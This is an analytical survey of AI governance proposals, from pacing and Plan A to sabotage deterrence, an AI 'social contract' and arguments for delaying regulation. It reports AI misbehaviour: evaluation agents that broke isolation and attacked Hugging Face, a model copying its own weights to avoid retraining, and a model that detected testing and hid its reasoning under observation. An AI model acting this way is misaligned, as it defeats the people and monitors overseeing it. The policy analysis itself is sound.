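People who hope to merge with machines before AI overtakes them need AI development to halt or slow first, so they have to combine two of the three options. They can do this because the options cover different things. Forgoing limits what anyone may build, competitive use lets the market determine who builds, and merging concerns how closely people and machines join. One law could forbid superintelligence, let companies compete to sell any weaker AI, and fund research on brain implants.

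A society can also change its policy over time. Bostrom, for example, advises reaching AGI quickly and then pausing before launching it, which would mean something like competition followed by a halt.

Different systems may need different policies. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that governments should let a technology spread widely if it favors defenders, and restrict it if it could help attackers cause a catastrophe. By that test, anyone might be allowed to use a program that repairs faulty software, but only approved laboratories could use one that designs biological viruses. Policies can also differ by country. A country with no frontier developers has little reason to regulate training, but may still want rules on how its hospitals and police use AI.

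New tools create new options. Two rival states that cannot see inside each other's data centers can ban large training runs, but they cannot safely agree to allow some and forbid others. Monitoring devices would let them make that agreement safely. The blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write the plan he describes in *Introducing Plan A* (2026), thinks such devices could be ready in one to two years.

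### Counting the combinations

Any policy on advanced AI has to answer at least six questions.

| Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| Who may build it? | Anyone; licensed companies; a national project; a joint international project |
| How capable may it be? | Narrow systems only; general systems up to the level of human experts; no cap |
| How fast may it improve? | No limit; a limited rate; a halt |
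| How autonomous may it be? | Tools that wait for instructions; agents that people supervise; independent agents that choose their own tasks |
| How closely may it join with people? | Separate; close working partnership; implants or emulation |
| How long does the rule last? | A fixed term; until stated conditions are met; permanently |

With four answers to the first question and three to each of the others, there are 4 × 3⁵ = 972 combinations. Some are contradictory. Nobody can enforce a speed limit if anyone may build AI without permission, which rules out 162 combinations. A narrow system can act alone within its one task, as an auction program does, but it can't choose its own tasks as an independent agent would, which rules out 108. Eighteen combinations have both faults, so 162 + 108 − 18 = 252 are ruled out and 720 remain.

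Each of the three familiar options covers many of these 720 combinations. Competitive use means that anyone may build, with no cap and no limit on pace. It leaves the other three questions open, so it covers 27 combinations. Forgoing means halting development or restricting it to narrow systems, permanently or until stated conditions are met, and covers 228. Merging concerns only the question about joining with people and is compatible with either of the other options. The remaining 465 combinations neither forgo advanced AI nor leave it to open competition. One example is a licensed industry that may build systems up to the level of human experts.

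The exact number of options means little. It would rise if each question allowed more answers, and some combinations hardly differ. Under a permanent halt, for example, the cap is nearly irrelevant. But a politician who supports "competition" or "a ban" has still left several of the six questions unanswered.

### Slowing down without stopping

The slowdown that Dario Amodei called for in September is one of the policies in between. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and let outside evaluators confirm that they have. He says he changed his mind about speed because AI has begun to accelerate the development of its successors, and because in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, without being asked to. He fears that a similar swarm could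 take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, as banks sometimes do with government supervisors.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need government support, because some agreements of this kind raise legal problems.
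3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones that each side can verify.

In November Amodei proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and control the pace of frontier AI development as a whole. He still considers a complete stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. His proposal would therefore delay the technology somewhat but require binding rules soon.

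Amodei thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, because models were too weak to show the faults that matter now. He writes that studying them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He believes that slowing down now, even by a year or two, would greatly reduce the danger. This is plausible, since researchers today have real cases of deception and escape to examine. But next year's models will be even more informative, so the same argument could always justify delaying a slowdown a little longer.

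Suppose AI would reach a dangerous level in two years at the current pace. Time horizons, doubling every 3.6 months, would grow about a hundredfold before then. To gain two more years, developers would have to stretch the doubling time to 7.2 months. Horizons would still more than triple every year, so most users would hardly notice the slowdown.

A speed limit on AI development needs something to measure, and Daniel Kokotajlo suggested one possibility in a podcast interview summarized by Rodriguez and Cox (2026). A company could be required to spend 80% of its computing power on serving customers and only 20% on research and development. A company that now spends 60% on research would have to cut that share by two-thirds. Inspectors could check the split more easily than progress itself, although better algorithms would let researchers do more with the remaining 20%.

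American companies probably don't have a lead of one or two years over Chinese ones, so a slowdown that long would depend on the third step. Kokotajlo is more hopeful about acting first at home, because he thinks Chinese progress largely follows American progress and would slow down with it.

### Delaying superintelligence until 2040

Kokotajlo's own group, the AI Futures Project, wants a much longer delay. Its *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, imagines how the world might adopt Plan A, which the group recommends but doesn't expect governments to follow. ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略* and Alexander's account describe the main stages.

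| Period | What happens in the scenario |
|---|---|
| 2029–2030 | The United States and China stop training new models but keep using existing ones. Most other countries join them. |
| Early 2030s | Companies resume training in inspected data centers, under a ceiling on capability that both governments raise together. |
| About 2035–2039 | The ceiling stays at the level of top human experts while people and AIs work on alignment. |
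| From 2040 | Governments give AIs that they consider fully aligned certain powers, and superintelligence follows. |

The two governments would track AI chips and gather them at sites both could inspect, as in the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted. The group expects inspectors to find about 98.5% of existing chips. A training run that took a month on all the monitored chips would take about five and a half years on the hidden 1.5%. The group estimates that a secret project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. But a normal training run uses only a small share of the world's chips, and a secret project could copy methods others published.

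Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look* that AI companies should be open about "everything but the model weights", the parameters that make a model work. Outsiders could then check for hidden loyalties or careless methods. Dozens of companies could also catch up with the leaders, so no single company or president would control the only powerful AI.

Alexander explains why the group doesn't propose a fifty-year delay. Arms control agreements often fail. The nuclear treaties between the United States and Russia lasted a few decades, but the Americans left the nuclear deal with Iran about two years after it took effect. A delay that long would also give hidden projects more time to succeed, and better chips and algorithms would eventually let small groups train dangerous systems.

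Life during this slowdown would change faster than at any time in history. Kokotajlo told Semafor that the group were "not exactly de-growthers". The scenario has the economy doubling roughly every year and only 8% of Americans in paid work by 2036–37, while everyone else lives on a "citizens' dividend" from the wealth that AI creates. These figures are guesses about an economy unlike any before it, so they are much less reliable than the group's account of how to track chips.

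If the deal collapsed, the world might have 10 to 100 times as much computing power as when it began, and a new race would be even faster. Governments would therefore have to destroy the data centers built since the deal. This is probably the plan's weakest part, because by then most people's income would depend on those data centers. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that switching AI off does more harm as a society comes to rely on it. If a government threatened to destroy data centers that its own citizens depended on, its rivals would have good reason to doubt the threat.

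The group estimates a 5% to 20% chance that governments will adopt something like Plan A, and Kokotajlo sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if they do. Together, these estimates imply a chance of about 4% to 17% that the world adopts the plan and avoids catastrophe. Kokotajlo compares the plan to playing Russian roulette with everyone and defends it only because he thinks the alternatives are worse.

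Larsen (2026) writes in *Plan A* that nobody has worked through a rival proposal as a scenario in nearly as much depth. Larsen helped write the plan, but the claim seems fair. The detail makes the plan easier to criticize, but it doesn't make the plan more likely to happen.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect states to restrain each other without a treaty. They think any state that saw a rival racing toward superintelligence would sabotage the project, because the system would endanger that state whether or not the rival kept control of it. If every state knows its project would be sabotaged, none has much reason to try. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

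A state would begin by spying on the project, then have insiders or hackers covertly sabotage the training. If that failed, it could openly attack the cooling systems or power supply, and finally bomb the data center. Burying the site would be a poor defense, since construction could take three to five times as long and rivals could interfere before it was finished. Alongside deterrence, states would pursue two other policies: keeping chips and dangerous models away from terrorists, and building up their own chip factories, armies and economies.

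The three criticize a voluntary moratorium as unenforceable because neither side could tell whether the other was cheating. Their own proposal has much the same problem. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) points out that deterrence works only if each country can see what its rivals are doing and can still stop it. Companies would need enough security to keep out terrorists but not enough to keep out foreign spies, which would be hard to arrange and hard to explain to customers.

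Gradual progress makes it even harder to know when to sabotage a rival's AI. Almost any government would notice a Manhattan Project, but not the moment when an ordinary commercial model became a threat. Attacking too early could start a war over a harmless product, and attacking too late would be useless. Even so, the threat of sabotage will probably exist whether or not anyone adopts it as a policy, so other plans have to allow for it.

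Hendrycks and colleagues want the risk of losing control of AI kept close to the limit they say the physicist Arthur Compton set for the first atomic test, which was a three-in-a-million chance of igniting the atmosphere. Kokotajlo's 15% is 50,000 times that limit.

### One project for the whole world

Governments could also build advanced AI together, so that no state would have to fear another's project. People often compare this idea to CERN, the European physics laboratory that many countries fund and use. An earlier model is the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States offered to place atomic energy under an international authority. The Soviet Union objected that the Americans would keep their bombs until the system was working, and the talks failed.

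A joint project would remove the main reason to race and make it easier to share the benefits. But it would also put the most powerful technology in the world in one place, where a thief, a faction or the AI itself would need to defeat only one set of defenses. Hendrycks and colleagues treat such a project as a less common form of monopoly and note that policymakers have shown less interest in it than in a national project.

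The ban that Scher and colleagues drafted could lead to a joint project once alignment research had succeeded. That order seems safer than starting with the project, because the inspectors would already be in place. A joint project founded now would need most of the same inspections as a ban to stop its members from running their own secret projects.

### A contract with AI systems

Maria Sekatskaya, a philosopher at Ruhr University Bochum and the University of Cologne, proposes in *Against Coercion* (2026) that people make an agreement with the AI systems themselves. She also considers two alternatives. A permanent worldwide freeze would be the safest of the three, but she sees almost no chance of it. Under containment, developers threaten to retrain or delete a system that disobeys, which gives the system a reason to hide its aims until it is strong enough to resist. She therefore favors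 a "synthetic social contract" in which people and AIs both have rights and duties.

She cites an experiment with Claude 3 Opus, an older Anthropic model, as evidence that containment encourages deception. In one setup, the model tried to copy its own weights out of the company's control 35% to 80% of the time, compared with 0.5% when it had no information about a planned change to its training.

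The contract would give AIs at least two rights. Deleting an AI would be a crime, and each AI would own its weights and the computing power it needs to exist. In return, AIs would pay taxes and answer to the courts. Sekatskaya would extend these rights gradually as each side proved trustworthy. She expects AIs to keep the contract because they would depend on human power grids and supply chains, and because other AIs would help suppress any AI that broke it.

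This reasonably explains why a somewhat capable AI might prefer peace. It is a weaker explanation for a superintelligence with robots, which could run the power stations itself. Sekatskaya accepts that this may happen and replies that a war would still be a needless risk. That may be true while people can do serious damage, but the risk would shrink as the AI became stronger.

The contract would also make mistakes harder to correct. She considers it manipulation to change a mature system's weights without its consent, so a developer that found a dangerous fault would have to persuade the system to accept treatment. Giving AIs the vote would create another problem. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, note that a digital mind could make a million copies of itself and win an election. A democracy would then have to deny some persons an equal vote, restrict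 copying, or give the most votes to whoever could afford the most copies.

A developer could meet part of the demand for continuity now by storing old models instead of deleting them. This would cost little and wouldn't take away anyone's power to switch a system off.

### Who would have the final say?

The six questions in the grid don't cover who makes the final decision when people and AI disagree. Adding this question with three answers (people, AI, or each in its own area) would increase the number of combinations from 720 to 2,160. The question became a public argument in November 2026, when Axios reported that some Anthropic employees think people should let superintelligent AI make certain decisions for them.

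Several of the people involved rejected this idea, which critics call "handoverism". According to Newsweek, Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favored surrendering human free will, and distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task such as driving a car. Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, also disavowed handing over control. Boaz Barak of OpenAI wants people to stay in charge by using trustworthy AIs to monitor the others. His approach requires a cap on the rate of progress, but he doesn't know how to set or enforce one.

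In *Being Against Handoverism*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that the companies have no better plan than a handover to AI, whatever they say in public. The only less bad alternative he knows of is not building superintelligence. He may well be right about the companies, since a firm can oppose a handover in principle while automating one decision after another.

Plan A includes a limited handover. In Alexander's description, human leaders would still run day-to-day policy after 2040, while aligned AIs would control things like nuclear weapons. If a president attempted a coup and ordered a launch, the AIs would refuse.

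Even this limited transfer raises a hard problem, because an AI veto that the president can cancel won't stop a determined president. But if nobody can cancel it, people have permanently given up a power and must be certain that the AI is safe. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion *What's the plan for Plan A legislation* called a handover within little more than a decade "indescribably abhorrent". Others may find it less frightening than nuclear weapons in human hands. Governments should decide whether to make such a transfer separately from how much ordinary work to give AI, because they can take back most ordinary work if something goes wrong.

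### Would most of these combinations fail?

Barnett and Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) describe four ways the world could respond to advanced AI. They rate the dangers of each, including "lock-in", which means harmful conditions that become very hard to reverse, such as a global dictatorship. MIRI thinks only one course is acceptable.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
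|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries build an "off switch" for AI development, then halt it | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| The US government races for global dominance | High | Low | High | High |
| Governments regulate lightly and companies carry on | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Countries threaten to sabotage each other's projects | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

MIRI's *Summary*, published in April 2026, concludes that every course except a halt is too dangerous. Each of the others could also lead to a different course. Barnett and Scher expect light regulation to give way, perhaps to a national project, as AI becomes important to armies. The leaders of such a project could join a halt if they saw the danger. Countries that grew tired of threats of sabotage might agree to a treaty.

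MIRI is probably right that most combinations would fail. A cap without inspectors encourages cheating, and a short pause with no plan for using the time achieves little. But if 95% of the 720 combinations were unworkable, 36 would remain, and MIRI's four broad scenarios can't rule out all of those. Plan A, for example, has the chip controls of a halt but lets many companies keep building under a ceiling. The ratings also come from people who already favored a halt. Someone who thought alignment was easier would rate several of the other scenarios better on loss of control.

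A halt can be unstable too. If a deal had a 5% chance of collapsing each year, it would have a 57% chance of lasting 11 years but only a 21% chance of lasting 30. In the same LessWrong discussion, a commenter called this the main reason to prefer Plan A to a much longer halt, arguing that an agreement against all progress can't last for millennia. MIRI would reply that a decade may be too short to solve alignment. Both concerns are serious, and nobody yet knows how long the research or the agreement would take.

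An unstable policy can still be worth adopting if it is likely to lead to a better one. For example, light regulation would make a later treaty easier if it required companies to report where their chips were, and harder if it let chips spread untracked. The off switch that Barnett and Scher propose consists of the laws, inspectors and equipment that governments would need to stop AI development. It could also lead to a better policy, because governments could build it before agreeing on whether to use it.

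### Comparing three proposals

Bostrom and colleagues offer twelve criteria for judging policies on superintelligence, grouped under efficiency, allocation, population and process. They want criteria that people with different politics could share, so they ask what should matter more than usual if superintelligence is coming. For example, a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who had never heard of AI would still share the risk, so she should receive some of the benefit. The table applies six of these criteria to Amodei's pacing, Plan A and deterrence.

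| Criterion | Pacing | Plan A | Deterrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast progress toward benefits | Delay of perhaps a year or two | Expert-level AI in the 2030s, superintelligence in 2040 | No delay to ordinary AI; no date for superintelligence |
| Safety | More time and outside checks for each model | Several years to study expert-level AI before going further | Discourages reckless projects but can't make any project safe |
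| Ability to prevent a global disaster | Limited until China agrees | Strong while the deal lasts | Depends on spotting the danger in time |
| Little disruption | Modest change from today's course | Most people lose their jobs within a decade | Risk that sabotage leads to war |
| Benefits for everyone | Not covered by the five principles for legislation | A dividend for citizens and a share for other countries | Strongest states probably gain most |
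| Ability to adapt | Legislators can change the limits | Governments can extend the pause but can't withdraw published research | Countries can't take back an attack |

A commenter on *AI 2040* at the Alignment Forum, a website for safety researchers, pointed out that publishing research, unlike keeping it secret, can't be reversed. Governments could reduce this risk by sharing research only with inspectors at first and publishing it later, though other companies would then take longer to catch up.

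Bostrom and colleagues also want a rich future society to spend at least a small part of its wealth on everyone's basic needs. They calculate that 5% of the world's output could give every person $40,000 a year if the economy grew to 50 to 75 times its 2017 size, which takes about six doublings. Output per person has recently doubled once every 35 years, and at that rate six doublings would take about two centuries. Under Plan A, with one doubling a year, they would take six years. Slowing down could therefore still leave enough for everyone within one lifetime, if governments agreed to share it.

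The criteria aren't weighted, so they can't determine which option is best overall. Plan A does best on safety and shared benefits, but it requires two governments that distrust each other to cooperate closely for a decade. Pacing offers less protection but could begin much sooner. A government could pursue both, since Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match its rules. Amodei's proposals could be the first stage of that plan.

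## Why postpone binding rules until more is understood?

Pacing, Plan A and a ban on superintelligence all eventually need binding policy. Some people who take the dangers of advanced AI seriously would still postpone it, letting companies keep building while governments watch, learn and enforce existing laws. Of the two imaginary bills that each allow three years for study, they would vote for the study bill and against the halt.

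### Waiting for the problem to take shape

Robin Hanson, the economist who told the White House to do nothing about AI, made a general case for waiting in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a 2019 interview. He argued that people usually understand a problem better later, and that the resources they save now will still be available then. He thinks useful work on a technology's dangers normally starts from concrete designs. If people in the year 1000 had been asked to work on nuclear war or social media addiction, he said, they could have founded an institute, but it would have had nothing useful to do for centuries.

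Hanson accepted one exception. If advanced AI appeared all at once and nobody could influence it afterwards, people would have to prepare early, because they couldn't know when it was coming. This is more likely if progress is "lumpy", meaning that it comes in a few large leaps. If the average expected wait is 200 years and AI could arrive in a single leap in any year, there is a 0.5% chance that it arrives next year, which is high enough to justify some work now. If it comes through thousands of small improvements, the wait might be 180 or 220 years, and AI almost certainly won't arrive next year. Hanson thought small improvements were the usual pattern, as with locomotives since about 1800.

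AI progress has been fairly steady, as Hanson expected, but much faster. He thought human-level AI was at least a century away, yet seven years later AI does many programming tasks that take skilled people a day. Even steady progress can be too fast for a legislature. At METR's latest rate, time horizons would grow 32-fold in 18 months, and complicated laws often take longer than that to pass. By Hanson's own test, it is also time to start, since researchers now have concrete systems to study and real incidents to learn from.

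His other argument, made on Overcoming Bias, is about governments. He wrote that voters in a democracy get the policies they want on issues they follow, while lobbyists, officials and advisers settle the rest. Voters have little experience of AI, so he expects politics to reduce the subject to whether there is a problem. If voters decide that there is, he predicts that these insiders will fight over what to do, with little evidence or proven expertise to guide them, and that the result will be worse than doing nothing.

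Hanson's description of politics is believable, but it doesn't clearly favor waiting. Voters are gaining experience with chatbots, not with the agents that companies test in private. If they first hear about those agents after a serious accident, they will probably ask an even cruder question than they would now. Bad regulation might at least buy time against a danger to human survival, as a reader of Hanson's post suggested, but it could also reassure people without making them safer.

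### Rules that outlast their reasons

Dean Ball, a policy writer who thinks people will need brain augmentation to keep up with AI, was the main drafter of the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan. That September, he told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that "regulation invites path dependency". Once a rule exists, an agency hires staff to apply it and companies arrange their business around it, so both have reasons to resist changing it. Ball took the technology seriously, putting the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80% to 90%, but he feared that early rules would help bring about the world they were meant to prevent.

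Lawmakers could aim at the wrong problem, for example by guarding against rogue AI when the greater danger was a few companies gaining too much power. They could choose the wrong tool. Ball's example is the compute threshold, and he would regulate companies instead of individual models. Lawmakers could also give the job to the wrong institution, such as an agency that the AI industry came to control.

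Ball was right that compute thresholds become outdated. Lawmakers who wrote one in early 2024 couldn't have known how much models would improve by the end of that year through computation used after training, which such a threshold doesn't count.

*AI as Normal Technology*, a Knight First Amendment Institute essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes a similar point about legal categories. A law that labels all AI used in hiring "high-risk" could treat a program that reads scanned forms the same as one that rejects applicants. A law that distinguishes only between fully automated decisions and all others gives companies no reason to develop new kinds of human oversight. But Narayanan and Kapoor don't think regulation must hold a technology back. American businesses bought more small drones after the aviation regulator set clear rules in 2016, because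 they now knew what they were allowed to do.

The lack of rules also creates path dependency, because companies build data centers, customers come to rely on the products, and investors gain a large stake in keeping things as they are. Once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can recall every copy.

Waiting is also a poor defense against industry control of the regulator. The economist George Stigler argued in a 1971 paper that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit, and The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* applies his argument to AI. AI companies could certainly do this, but if AI succeeds, they will be richer and better connected in five years than they are today, and governments will depend on them more.

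### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but can't yet foresee its harmful effects. By the time the effects are obvious, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. He mentioned a British royal commission from the early days of the car, which thought the most serious problem was the dust that cars threw up from unpaved roads. Later generations understood traffic and smog much better, but by then they had built their cities around cars.

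Leaded gasoline is a closer parallel to the argument about AI rules. American companies began selling it in 1923, and several workers who made the additive died of lead poisoning the following year. In 1926 a committee appointed by the Surgeon General found no good grounds for a ban and asked for further study. For the next few decades, the companies that profited from lead paid for most of the research on it, so waiting for evidence let them decide what evidence was collected. The United States began to phase out leaded gasoline only in the 1970s, and the last country to sell it for cars stopped in 2021.

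Lawmakers have more time if people come to rely on AI slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to take decades because organizations change slowly. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station because owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work inside them. If AI spreads at that pace, lawmakers can watch its effects on jobs and schools for years before those effects become hard to reverse. But a dangerous system could do harm before anyone outside the company that built it had used it.

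Collingridge advised people to prefer decisions they could easily correct and to look for signs that they had made a mistake. He didn't recommend either early regulation or waiting. The reason is option value, the benefit of keeping a choice open until people know more. His advice applies to rules as much as to machines. A legislature can quickly repeal a reporting requirement, but it can't recall a model's weights after they are published.

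### Preparing for harm instead of predicting it

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to focus on reducing uncertainty and on resilience, the ability to absorb a shock and limit the damage. They distrust policies based on the probability of an AI catastrophe. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from millions of earlier ones, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the deck, but there is no such record or precise model for an AI catastrophe, so experts' estimates differ enormously. They also argue that a liberal government shouldn't restrict people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

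They would start with measures that help however AI turns out, such as funding research on risks, building early warning systems, protecting whistleblowers and helping software companies find their own weak points before attackers do. They would also promote competition and open models, but more cautiously. They think superintelligence is unlikely, but if they are wrong, these policies would make it harder to control. As an example of learning from harm, they mention the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading probably helped cause a sudden plunge in American share prices. Regulators then added new circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too fast.

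That worked because the market recovered within the hour and nobody died. Resilience is an excellent policy for accidents that a society can survive and study, but a much weaker one for loss of control, where society might not recover from the first serious failure. The objection to acting on contested beliefs also applies to inaction, because a government that adds no safeguards is relying on the belief that the risk is low, which many reasonable people also reject.

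Some resilience measures also need binding rules. Companies will not reliably report embarrassing accidents unless the law makes them, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that monitoring AI may require regulation. They mainly object to licenses, bans on open models and other attempts to keep powerful AI in a few hands. In a later guide on their site, Normal Tech, they wrote that institutions will have to react nimbly to effects nobody can foresee, rather than rely on "the false comfort of prediction". To react nimbly, governments need to find out quickly when something has gone wrong.

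### Who would produce the evidence?

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that demanding strong evidence before making any rules can prevent that evidence from appearing. Companies know most about their own systems and choose what to publish. Microsoft, for example, never issued a public report explaining why its Bing chatbot had threatened users in 2023. Some harms are also harder to measure than others. A tester can easily catch a model insulting an ethnic group, but may miss subtler prejudices in how it describes people.

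A record without accidents can be misleading. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart on its tenth, in 1986. A craft with a one-in-ten chance of failing on each flight would still have a 39% chance of completing nine in a row.

Casper and his coauthors also question the motives behind some calls for delay. They quote a doctor who told the US Congress in 1965 that it should take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", and compare this with almost interchangeable recent statements about AI. They found that five of the seventeen people who wrote a prominent article calling for evidence-based AI policy had undisclosed ties to technology companies. Such ties are a good reason to check who is speaking, but they don't make the argument wrong, and the reasons Hanson, Narayanan and Kapoor have given are just as good or bad whether or not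 any company agrees with them.

The paper's main contribution is a distinction between two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with AI, like a ban on a food ingredient. Process regulation governs how they do it, like a law requiring nutrition labels. Casper and colleagues accept that ignorance can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these help to end the ignorance. They list 15 goals for process rules.

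| Purpose | Goals |
|---|---|
| Giving governments expertise | An AI governance institute |
| Knowing what exists | Registering frontier models; documenting each model's intended uses and basic facts; documenting computing power |
| Finding dangers | Internal risk assessments; independent risk assessments |
| Showing what the developer will do about them | Plans to reduce risks; documented security measures; documented shutdown procedures |
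| Learning from use | Monitoring reports after release; incident reports; labels on AI-generated content |
| Letting others check | Access to documents for regulators and, with redactions, the public; comparison of companies' documents in court; whistleblower protection |

The goals rely mostly on documents because companies now have a reason not to write dangers down. Lawyers often warn engineers that an email about a possible defect could end up before a jury. If the law required every developer to record its risk assessments, a missing or careless assessment would count against the company instead. A court could also compare a company's assessment with what other developers had done.

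Casper and colleagues answer two objections. The first is that developers may find the duties burdensome, but the largest ones have already promised to do much of this work. The second is that the information could lead to stricter regulation later. That would happen only if it persuaded lawmakers that stricter regulation was necessary, and Casper and colleagues think a democracy shouldn't need protection from such information.

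They underestimate the cost of some process rules. Registering a model takes little effort, but an independent assessment can be expensive and may expose trade secrets. The two kinds of regulation are also harder to separate than they look. A duty to document any shutdown procedure concerns process, while a duty to have one limits what a company may build. Even so, most of the 15 goals would be easy to drop if they proved useless, so Ball's warning about lock-in applies much less to them than to a licensing system. Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend "evidence-seeking policies", so the two pairs of arguments differ less than their titles suggest.

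Evidence may also become harder to collect as models improve. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Astra model could tell about half the time that it was being tested. When testers told it that someone was reading its written reasoning, it wrote much less. The testers said they couldn't tell whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. A government that waits for better test results may never get them.

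### The bill that came too early

California's SB 1047 was the first major fight in America over whether rules for frontier models were premature. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. It would have required developers to have a written safety plan and a way to shut the model down completely before training it. Before release, they would have had to assess whether the model could cause or enable mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. They would also have had to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. OpenAI opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024, saying that the approach to AI must rest on "empirical evidence and science".

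In Hyperdimensional's *The Timing of AI Regulation*, written while the bill was before the legislature, Ball argued that California had time to wait. He thought people who disagreed had to believe three things at once:

1. Models would jump from being almost harmless to being able to cause a catastrophe.
2. Those models would be out of control, because developers released them openly or guarded them badly, or because a malicious group built its own.
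3. Governments would stay indifferent while this happened, over perhaps 6 to 18 months.

Ball found the first believable but the combination very unlikely. He expected evidence of danger to push the federal government to act, and he thought Congress would write a better bill and was the more suitable legislature to do so. He wrote that the federal government could move fast in response to a threat, as it had in the pandemic.

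Ball gave no probabilities, but if each of the three steps had an independent 50% chance, the chance of all three would be 12.5%. Ball could then say that the worried side is probably wrong, but the risk of being too late to prevent a catastrophe would still be far higher than most people would accept. His argument therefore works only if the combination is extremely unlikely, and showing that takes much more than doubting each step.

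### After the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity evaluation with agents that it believed were isolated from one another and from the outside world. METR found in August that about 1,200 of them had communicated on an unauthorized message board and that about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation was scored. According to The New Indian Express, some agents sacrificed copies of themselves so that the group could succeed.

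Neither Ball nor Narayanan and Kapoor had expected an attack quite like this one. In 2024 Ball thought companies that kept their models private could watch how customers used them and cut off anyone who misused them, but the July attack did not come from a customer. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that AI's risks arise mainly from deployment, not development. MacCarthy and Beier (2026), in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, point out that the July attack, like similar ones on government websites in Australia and the United States, came from unreleased models. They conclude that the law must cover development and testing as well as products.

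SB 1047 would have only partly addressed the break-in. Its requirements for a shutdown capability before training and prompt incident reports could have helped. But its main requirement to assess a model for danger didn't apply while a developer was only training or testing the model. People who favor waiting can fairly say that lawmakers in 2024 focused on the wrong stage. Their opponents can reply that California could have amended an existing law, and that its officials would have had two years of practice applying it.

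On ChinaTalk's podcast *ModelTalk*, the writers Nathan Lambert and Jasmine Sun discussed why the break-in got the public's attention when years of warnings about extinction had not. Sun thought it had combined with popular anger about data centers. By September, the heads of several leading companies were asking for a slowdown.

Washington's main answer was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29, two years to the day after Newsom's veto. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

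1. The company monitors its models' abilities and behavior during training and use, and keeps them from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks it again.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The Accord creates no legal duties. It says that laws might eventually make sense, but Trump called it morally binding and said that companies should police themselves. *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) objects that no public authority receives the reports or can punish anyone. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that even the signatories' allies read the Accord differently. Dario Amodei called it "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's adviser, presented it as the companies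 accepting responsibility for safety.

Supporters of waiting can see the Accord as evidence that the current approach works, since the companies agreed within about two months on controls aimed at a specific, proven fault. Congress can make those controls compulsory if they succeed. But those who favor early rules can point out that the companies responsible for several of these incidents are now in charge of preventing the next ones. The text supports both readings, and only the companies' later conduct can show which is right. The public may never learn about that conduct, because the auditors' findings go to each company's own board.

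Congress has done less than the White House. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, notes that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan already had a draft federal bill in June, so the break-in can't have prompted it. They later introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require safety frameworks and incident reports and give the government an emergency power to shut models down. TheZvi, in *AI #179 Part 2*, objects that the act would permanently stop states from enforcing their own rules, even if the one federal official in charge of enforcement chose to do nothing. This is the kind of lock-in Ball warned about, except that it would lock in the absence of a rule.

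By early December Congress hadn't passed the bill. Five months is a short time for major legislation, so this doesn't refute Ball's forecast.

Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, doubts that new legislation is necessary. Townhall's *Even After an AI Cyberattack* (2026) quotes him as saying that the legal system for cyberattacks already works well and mainly needs enforcing and adapting. His opinion matters because his company was the victim. But American hacking law mostly covers intentional break-ins, and nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack. In November California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of poor safeguards. The case will test how far existing law reaches, but only after the harm has occurred, and it will probably take several years.

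### Where Ball stands now

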